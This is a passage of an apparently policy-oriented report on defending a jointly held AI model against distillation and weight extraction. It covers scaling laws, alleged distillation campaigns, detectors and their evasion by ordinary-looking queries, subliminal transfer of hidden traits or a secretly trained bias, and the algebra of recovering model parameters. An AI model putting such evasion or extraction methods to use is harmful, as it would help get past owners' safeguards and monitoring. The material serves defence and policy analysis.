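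The last factor shrinks as the student grows or is trained on more data, so a large enough student with enough data approaches its teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher with long training is therefore as good as a large one with short training if both predict text equally well. The formula always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher, although some students in the experiments reached a lower one.

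Improving the teacher has two opposite effects. It lowers the first term, L_T, but raises 1/L_T^c₀, because the student finds a better teacher harder to imitate. When the teacher is far better than the student could become alone, the middle factor is close to 1 and the formula simplifies to L_T plus K/L_T^c₀, where K stands for the last factor. Suppose c₀ is 3, and K is 5 for a weak student and 2.5 for a stronger one. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

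| Teacher's loss | Weak student's loss | Stronger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.82 | 2.66 |
| 2.0 | 2.63 | 2.31 |
| 1.6 | 2.82 | 2.21 |

The weak student does best with the middle teacher and gains nothing from a better one, while the stronger student continues to benefit. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They attribute it to a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, which is only partly due to their difference in size.

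The capacity gap gives a jointly held model some protection against distillers with weak students, but they can get around it by using a larger base model, collecting more data or choosing a weaker teacher. Keyholders with access to earlier versions of the joint model could choose a teacher from among them.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student trained on ordinary text always catches up with a distilled one if both get enough data or computing power. Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only below a certain budget, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Anyone distilling another party's model meets the second condition, since that party has already paid for the teacher.

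The law describes students trained from scratch to predict text, using all of the teacher's probabilities. An outside distiller normally starts from a pretrained base model, gets only the teacher's text, and wants skills that the loss on web pages measures poorly. The capacity gap probably applies there too, as the difficulties with strong teachers in the previous section suggest, but the fitted numbers may not.

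### How much computing power distillation saves

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether developers with little computing power can use distillation to keep up with those that have much more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Epoch AI first compares models distilled from R1 with models that needed more computing power in their original training to reach the same scores. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. These results differ too much to rely on either test, so Epoch AI also looks for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one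 part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

From this Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can save several-fold in computing power but probably not ten-fold. A four-fold saving, for example, would still leave a distiller with a ten-fold disadvantage in computing power two and a half times behind. The estimate combines savings in tokens with savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch AI also says that the models distilled from R1 had access to R1's output probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. This correction makes the R1 evidence more relevant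 to outside distillers, who could do the same with text alone if they can get the reasoning traces.

A member with a tenth of the joint project's computing power would face the same ten-fold gap. By Epoch AI's estimate, distillation would bring that member much closer to the joint model's general ability, but still short of it. Distillation can save much more computing power for someone who wants only a narrow set of skills, which is consistent with the result on Natural Questions.

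### The dispute over the size of the effect

The disagreement over how much a distiller depends on the teacher mostly concerns Chinese developers, whom American companies accuse of distilling their models.

CNAS infers that distillation has a large effect from the effort firms put into it. These are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and CNAS thinks running such campaigns without a payoff would be "a remarkable strategic error." This is good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost, but the cost may be low. Guo and colleagues used about $10,000 worth of computing time to create R1's fine-tuning data with their own models. Buying answers from a competitor and hiding the purchase costs more, but a modest gain could still justify it.

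CNAS also notes that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, and suspects that Chinese developers get it from American models instead. Beren agrees that they prefer models to human experts, because models are much cheaper. But he argues that American laboratories pay experts billions of dollars for the same kind of material, and that China has plenty of experts who could supply it. If he is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs and slow them down but would not stop them.

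Lambert argues that distillation's effect is shrinking because reinforcement learning is growing. In his earlier Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he writes that most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's own attempts, which the teacher's text can't replace.

R1's development partly supports Lambert. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which Beren cites, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. Its base model's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have gained some of their skill indirectly. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. It reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model, so reinforcement learning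 can evidently produce reasoning without a teacher. But the 32-billion-parameter comparison shows that reinforcement learning was a poor replacement for distillation in a smaller model, at least with the methods of early 2025.

Lambert thinks, however, that distillation is probably very useful when a developer enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A first set of answers from a leading model gives the developer something to build on, though a great deal of work remains. A jointly held model that was well ahead of all others would be strong in many such fields, so distilling it could add a lot there even if distillation now adds little in established fields.

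A controlled comparison would settle much of this question. CNAS explains that it would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The base model and its training data belong to the Chinese developer, while the records of the distilled answers are scattered among American providers. The two runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this might reflect either distillation or their developers' focus on commercially useful skills. The nearest public substitute is the comparison with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it compares distillation with reinforcement learning rather than measuring what distillation adds to a full training process that includes both.

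Sources also disagree about whether a copy must be worse than the original. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 says that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests. The next day Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied with results for Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1, which critics allege was distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave both models ten tasks that required finding and exploiting real security flaws his team had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 did better overall. The flaws were not public, so Zhipu AI could hardly have trained the model for this test.

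Lebovic's results are good evidence that a Chinese model beat Opus 4.6 at this kind of work. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because nobody outside Zhipu AI knows how much of GLM 5.1's training came from Claude, or whether the distilled data made it good at finding flaws. Ten tasks from one field also can't refute a claim about full performance, and Lebovic notes that newer American models beat GLM 5.1. His weaker claim, that a distilled model can exceed its teacher in some fields, is well founded. Lambert also believes that Anthropic distilled a smaller Claude model from a larger one, and that the smaller model was for a time the better of the two. Keyholders should therefore not assume that a model distilled from the joint model can't surpass it.

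### What the student loses

Broad knowledge is the clearest loss. Students gave fewer correct facts after training on ChatGPT's conversations, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that rely on recalling knowledge. R1's students also lost more on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, than on MATH. As the questions about Wikipedia topics show, a distiller can add facts on a chosen subject, but only by asking the teacher for them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

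It is still an open question how much skill at long tasks, such as a research project or a large piece of software that takes many hours, passes to a student. There is much less evidence about these tasks. R1's students solved self-contained problems in a single answer. Nearly all of their training samples were also single exchanges, and Guo and colleagues warn that this may limit R1's own ability in longer conversations. A student's small errors can also accumulate over a long task. Lebovic's tests allowed each model up to 25 million tokens, so GLM 5.1 could evidently sustain some long tasks, but its developer may have taught it that through reinforcement learning. CNAS expects a teacher's value as a grader to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens and 10 million.

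### What comes along with the skills

A student can learn to refuse requests if its training data contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. But a distiller can easily avoid this protection by deleting refusals from the data, or by collecting only answers to harmless questions that teach the same skill.

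Other safeguards are outside the model, so a student can't learn them directly. In DeepSeek's own tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time when a separate system screened its conversations. Joint custody would rely even more heavily on outside controls, including monitoring, limits on permitted uses and the keyholders' votes, and none of these would apply to a student.

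A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher instructed to love cats wrote sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removed anything that was not a number or a separator. A student trained on these numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and did not observe it when the teacher and student had different base models.

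Later work suggests that the effect is fragile even when the base model is the same. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the test began with the same instructions as its training, and in 12.9% when it began with none. These experiments used small open models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method is not public, so it may be less fragile in large models.

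Hidden traits should therefore be a minor concern for an outsider whose base model is unrelated to the joint one. A member of the coalition is more exposed, because it might well start from the project's base model. If another party has secretly trained the joint model to favour that party's interests, the bias could conceivably pass into the member's private student, and filtering the answers might not remove it.

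### What part of a jointly held model a student would embody

A student would learn the joint model's methods for solving the problems the distiller had asked it about, as far as the student's base model already had the knowledge to use them. It would gain much of what the coalition's own reinforcement learning had added, since the joint model's solutions show the methods that training had produced. It would not gain most of the knowledge from the coalition's original training run, and it might not gain the ability to work on one task for a long time. The student's owner could run and change it without asking anyone.

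How serious this is depends on what the parties wanted custody to prevent. If they feared a single narrow capability, such as finding security flaws, a student could pose most of the same danger. If they wanted to stop any one party from having the most capable general model to itself, a student would remain less capable than the coalition's model as long as the coalition kept a large advantage in computing power. That protection would weaken as better base models became available outside the coalition, because the same stored answers could then train a better student.

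## Distillation campaigns against deployed models and the defences

A model's owner can see the accounts and questions used in a distillation campaign, because they pass through its service, but not the training that follows, which happens on someone else's machines. Since February 2026, American developers and government agencies have published much of what they saw, nearly all of it about Chinese companies.

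### What model owners and governments reported

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is the most detailed early account. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against written criteria, a use of a teacher model that Lambert considers unimportant at scale.

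Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The keyholders of a joint model should expect distillers to switch just as quickly whenever they approve an upgrade.

CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and adds that even a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 by orders of magnitude. But the exchanges were split very unevenly among the three labs. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 4.3 billion used to fine-tune R1.

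Other developers have published less. According to CNAS, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, but did not name who was responsible. OpenAI wrote of a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillers who adapted as its protections changed.

The volumes then grew. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts,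 or roughly 860 per account. International Business Times' *DeepSeek And Alibaba Are Closing The AI Gap* (2026) reports another 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek, about 80 times the number attributed to it in February.

Internazionale reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of generating some of the newer traffic by passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and keeping its answers as training data.

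The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published the US government's fullest account of Chinese distillation campaigns in an advisory on 8 September 2026. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI), and list the American models each used. Moonshot, for example, took data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of how these companies develop their models.

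The list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. DeepSeek's own paper describes R1's fine-tuning data as the output of DeepSeek's models, and outsiders can't check which account is right.

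Chinese researchers have described some of their distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November report, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, but they make it hard to argue that the practice is rare.

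### China's reply and the limits of attribution

China rejects the accusations. After the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chinese officials were milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, Reuters reports.

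The evidence linking the accounts to the companies is fairly strong. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has not published the underlying records.

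The evidence linking the campaigns to the Chinese state is weaker. The agencies write only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

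It is also unclear how much of the traffic was used to train student models. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, which also served unrelated customers, and the agencies say MiniMax used Claude for its own programming work. The counts could therefore overstate the training data from known campaigns, but they leave out any undetected campaigns.

### Detecting the traffic

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four groups: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for typical distillation prompts and other tools to look for accounts acting together. A single request for a careful data analysis is innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are a sign of distillation.

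*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the best public comparison of defences. It tested six distillation methods and ten defences under matched conditions. The teachers were open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 8 billion. The distiller saw only text and, in most tests, asked 1,000 questions.

Three of the ten defences inspect questions before the model answers them. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, learn what ordinary questions look like in this form, and flag any batch of 50 questions that differs too much from ordinary ones.

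| Detector | Ordinary-looking batches from a distiller caught | Templated batches from a distiller caught | Innocent batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary-looking questions came mostly from real users' chats. The templated ones came from QEDKS, a method that expands three starting questions into about a thousand through templates and follow-ups. Only four innocent batches were available for the last column, so PRADA's 25% represents one false alarm.

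Distillers who asked ordinary questions lost accuracy with the Qwen models but not with the Llama models. With the Qwen models, plain training on the answers gave an average accuracy of 57.6% over six tests, compared with 63.3% for the templated method. With the Llama models, plain training was ahead by 61.1% to 59.1%.

These detectors read only the text of the questions. A provider can also check identities, payments and networks, so it can probably catch outsiders better than the benchmark indicates. Even so, finding campaigns does not seem to have stopped them from growing, based on Anthropic's numbers for the spring and summer.

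### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding the reasoning trace takes little effort, and it lowered the student's performance by about 8 percentage points in the experiment by Griot and colleagues. But a user can still ask for reasoning as part of an answer. Anthropic saw DeepSeek give Claude finished answers and request a step-by-step account of the thinking that might have produced them. This reconstruction may not match the hidden trace, but a student may still be able to learn from its steps. Anthropic now screens for such requests. CNAS considers American models still vulnerable to prompts that draw out their actual traces.

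### Answers that teach less

Another approach is to change the answers so that they remain useful to a reader but harm a student that trains on them. Savani and colleagues introduced the best-known version, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. If p(x) is the model's usual probability for token x, antidistillation sampling makes the chance of picking x proportional to

exp(log p(x)/τ + λ·Δ(x)).

Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would become by learning to produce x. The owner can't see the real student, so it uses a small stand-in model with weights θ, which gives each token a probability q(x). Training on x moves the stand-in's weights in the direction ∇log q(x). If ℓ is the stand-in's loss on some test, the move changes that loss in proportion to

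Δ(x) = ∇ℓ · ∇log q(x) ≈ [log q(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log q(x; θ)] / ε.

The approximation on the right needs only two copies of the stand-in: an ordinary copy and one whose weights the owner has shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the ordinary copy does.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the model usually picks the token that harms the student. A token with a probability of 0.001 would stay rare even with the +0.5 bonus, which keeps the text sensible.

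Liu and colleagues tested this method and two others. DOGe retrains the last layer of the teacher so that its answers mislead students, and trace rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the user receives it. The table gives the students' average accuracy in per cent:

| How the student learned | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on answers | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
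| Templated questions (QEDKS) | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own (SODA) | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student did better with the defence than without it. All three defences seem to have done poorly, but this may be because the students had gained little accuracy from the training in the first place. In a separate test with the Llama models, plain training gave 60.7% accuracy with 100 answers and 60.5% with 10,000. The defences might have a larger effect on a campaign that collects billions of tokens of reasoning, but this benchmark can't show whether they would.

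All three methods alter the answers that honest customers receive. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and the proposed method derives those numbers from the meaning of the question and from how often the same account has asked something similar. If two accounts each ask their first question about a topic, they get the same random numbers, so their answers are more alike than they would be by chance. A customer with a single account notices no difference, because the answers that account receives follow the usual probabilities and are independent of one another.

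The defence hinders a distiller with many accounts. In the simplest case, where there are no prompts and the model only generates samples, K accounts that each make T requests receive only T different samples between them, instead of K × T. Diao and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a student's error on new data can differ from its error on the training data. The bound normally shrinks like 1/√(KT), but with the defence it shrinks only like 1/√T, so for 50 accounts it is about seven times larger. In experiments with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the teacher, the defence also made students worse at mathematics and programming.

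The September advisory recommends that providers alter answers only for suspected distillers, for example by making the reasoning shallower, without telling them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about such changes. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation will get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Watermarks that show up in a student

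A watermark could help an owner prove that a student learned from its model, though it does not hinder training. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary to favour, and the model adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. This would raise a combined probability of 25% to 71%. Readers do not notice because a different quarter is favoured at each position.

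A student trained on the marked text may pick up a slight preference for the same favoured tokens. The owner can test for this by counting those tokens in text from the suspected student. In 10,000 tokens, a model not trained on the marked text should produce about 2,500 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 43. If the suspected student produces 2,650, the excess is about 3.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

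Diao and colleagues cite Sander and colleagues, who found such traces even when only a small part of the student's training text was watermarked. Liu and colleagues could not reliably reproduce this. For plain training on answers, the probability of such a count by chance was 0.32 with the watermark and 0.36 without it, so the test detected nothing. For the templated method, it was about 3 in 100 million in both cases, so the test would have flagged even a student that had never seen a watermarked answer. Two other watermarking methods left no usable signal in any student.

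These students trained on only 1,000 answers, at most about 1.5 million tokens. A student trained on billions of tokens should absorb much more of the watermark. Liu and colleagues also translated watermarked answers into French and back before training, which lowered the students' accuracy by 5 to 11 points. A distiller who tried to remove a watermark this way would therefore lose much of the benefit of distillation.

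The tenth defence, DuFFin, requires no watermark. It gives the owner's model and the suspect model the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers agree. Liu and colleagues compared three real students of a teacher model with four models that had not learned from it. Of the 12 possible pairs of a student and a non-student, the student scored higher in only 2, where guessing would give 6. The highest score went to a model that had not learned from the teacher but came from the same developer. Evidence of this quality could hardly support an accusation under an agreement between governments.

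### The crackdown of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their detection and blocking in the autumn. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), this delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model that had been planned for November. Z.AI released a smaller model instead. The same report says that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if they lost all access to distillation.

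If the estimate is right, distillation is worth three to six months to DeepSeek. This supports Lambert's and Beren's view that a cut-off would slow Chinese developers without stopping them. But the estimate is a second-hand report of an internal guess, and other restrictions make the effect hard to isolate. On 19 November the United States also began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced chips abroad, which could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

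After two providers cracked down on distillation, distillers moved to a third. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese companies have turned to distilling Google's latest models. If every member of a coalition offered the joint model through its own service, distillers could likewise go to the member with the weakest controls.

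### The legal response

Distillation is not illegal in itself. The main legal obstacle is contract law. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. CNAS thinks using false credentials may also count as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law. These contracts and US laws are difficult to enforce against a company in China.

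The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, made distillation a matter of national policy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of federal agencies. The government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and regrets that the memorandum omits export controls on chips.

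The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, but it was still a proposal when CNAS described it in June.

CNAS reports that American companies hesitate to share evidence of distillation with each other because of antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. It wants the government to issue guidance that permits sharing when the contents of messages are left out. The parties to a joint model could deal with some of these legal problems by consenting to shared monitoring in their founding agreement.

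### A keyholder who distils through valid access

A keyholder does not need false accounts or resold access, because the joint arrangement entitles it to use the model. It could ask the model its own questions, or store the answers that its ministries, hospitals and companies receive in their work.

Suppose that 100,000 people in one member country each use 10,000 tokens of the model's output a day. Together they use one billion. The fine-tuning data for R1 came to about four billion tokens, so four days of ordinary use produce that much text. If the member prefers to generate special training data and hide it in its normal traffic, the time depends on how much it dares to add:

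| Extra traffic, as a share of ordinary use | Extra tokens per day | Days to reach 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 billion | 4 |
| 10% | 100 million | 40 |
| 1% | 10 million | 400 |

The campaign in the first row would be conspicuous, but the one in the second might pass for an ordinary rise in demand. These are minimum times, because a distiller discards wrong answers, as DeepSeek did. If it keeps only half of what it collects, each time doubles.

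Stored everyday conversations need no extra traffic, but they are probably worse training data, because most would concern letters, summaries and routine programming. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT learned mainly ChatGPT's style. A member with a large research sector would collect better material, because its scientists would be asking hard questions anyway. The allegation about Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers suggests that at least two companies thought live traffic was worth keeping.

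Most defences against outsiders assume deception. A keyholder has a genuine identity and network, and the parties expect heavy use from one another, so only the prompts might reveal distillation. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case, and the detectors caught at most 5% of the ordinary-looking batches. The method of Diao and colleagues has no effect on someone who uses one account. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, and a partner with valid access fits neither part.

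Altering the answers would still be technically possible, but it is politically awkward. Changing everybody's answers would give all the parties a less useful model, while changing only the suspect's would mean secretly giving one keyholder a different model from the others, the kind of manipulation that joint custody is supposed to rule out. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders could agree to do this to a seventh, and every member would then have reason to doubt the answers it was getting.

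A watermark could in principle work against a keyholder, because it does not depend on deception. The parties would have to agree on who holds the watermark's secret key, since anyone with it could write marked text to frame another member. They would also need the right to test one another's models. Even a clear result could have an innocent explanation, because people publish the answers they get, and a model might pick up the mark by training on ordinary web pages.

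### Shared logs, query budgets and limits on output

The parties could keep a common log of how many tokens each uses, when, and for what kind of task. This log would reveal the first row of the table within days and could raise questions about the second. Logging the full text would reveal more, but it would also create another dataset for distillation and expose each government's questions to the others. As a compromise, the parties could encrypt the text under the same kind of threshold scheme as the weights and open a sample only when enough of them see cause. They could also monitor use inside the secure hardware, though this would catch templated questions more easily than ordinary ones.

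The figures in the table can be used to set a query budget, which limits how much each member can query the model. If a member's daily limit is 10% above its ordinary use, it needs at least 40 days to collect special training data on the scale of R1's. By then the parties may have replaced the model with a better one, although the stored answers remain useful.

Budgets do much less to protect a single skill. Gudibande and colleagues needed only 6,000 questions to teach a student model most of what ChatGPT could add on one type of factual question. At the average length of R1's samples, 6,000 worked solutions are about 32 million tokens, which the country in the example uses in 46 minutes. The parties would therefore need separate, much smaller budgets for the fields that worry them most. A limit of one million tokens a day for finding security flaws would allow perhaps 190 such solutions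 a day, so collecting 6,000 would take about a month. Enforcing the limit requires a classifier that can recognise the field, and members would argue about borderline cases.

Limits on the type of output are easier to enforce. The service can return text without probabilities and keep reasoning traces inside the secure hardware. For sensitive fields, the parties could replace open conversation with narrow applications. For instance, a member might submit a program and receive a repaired version without an explanation of how the model found the flaw. The member could still train another model on the repaired programs, but they would reveal less of the method. The shared model would also be less useful to members, because a user who can't see the reasoning has to trust the result or check it independently.

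All these limits assume that every request passes through a service that the parties control together. If the key is split but a single operator runs the model, that operator holds the plaintext weights and can run as many prompts as its computers allow without recording them in the shared log, so budgets could bind every member except the operator. Protected computation prevents this if the secure hardware counts usage itself and the key service releases the key only to software that enforces the limits. Raising a budget would then require the same consent as any other change to the model.

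## Recovering a model's parameters through API queries

The numerical outputs an API returns help a distiller, but they can also be used to work out some of the model's weights. Someone who recovered all the weights this way would have the joint model without training anything. Researchers have recovered all the weights of small networks and one layer of a few commercial language models.

### Similar behaviour and identical numbers

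A distilled student may answer many questions differently from its teacher. Functional equivalence is a much stricter standard, which *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as giving the same raw output for every possible input.

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 3, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies the result by 4. Another neuron does the same with weights of 6 and 2. Both turn an input of 1 into 12, and they give the same output for every other input too, so no query can reveal which pair of weights is in the file. Reordering the neurons within a layer also changes the file without changing any output. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains that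 researchers therefore try to recover an equivalent network rather than the original weights.

For the parties to a joint model, the escape of an equivalent network would be as serious as the escape of the original file, because the two behave identically. To investigate a suspected leak, however, the parties would have to undo any rescaling and reordering before comparing the suspect weights with those in the vault. Agreement on test questions would be much weaker evidence than matching weights, because matching predictions do not identify a network's parameters, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extraction meets Distillation*.

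### Solving for a small model

For simple models, recovering the parameters is school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, begin with logistic regression, which turns d inputs into the probability of a yes. With two inputs, the model is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β)),

which rearranges to

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β.

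Each query that returns a probability therefore gives one linear equation. There are three unknowns, so three suitable queries are enough. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment from an applicant's income and debt, both on a standard scale:

| Income (x₁) | Debt (x₂) | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + β = 1 |
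| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

The solution is β = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −0.5. The customer can now compute the lender's answer for any applicant. For example, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 gets a probability of 0.62. Recovering a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this type. They also tried the method on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. They used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

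In one of their experiments, they closely copied a model's behaviour without enough equations to determine its parameters. The face-recognition model had 412,160 parameters, and they solved for them with only 41,216 equations. The copy's probabilities still differed from the original's by only about a thousandth.

If the lender returned only yes or no, the answers to the three queries would be no, yes and no, and many different weights would give the same answers. For example, doubling all three parameters would change the probabilities but never the decision. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying some models took up to 100 times more queries when the probabilities were hidden, although the copies still matched the originals on over 99% of inputs.

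### The last layer of a language model

Part of a large language model is almost as simple. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. Its last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token, and multiplying the two gives the logits:

z = W · g.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size, h. The 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, so its 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure hidden sizes that OpenAI had kept secret.

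The following toy model has five tokens and a hidden size of 2. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
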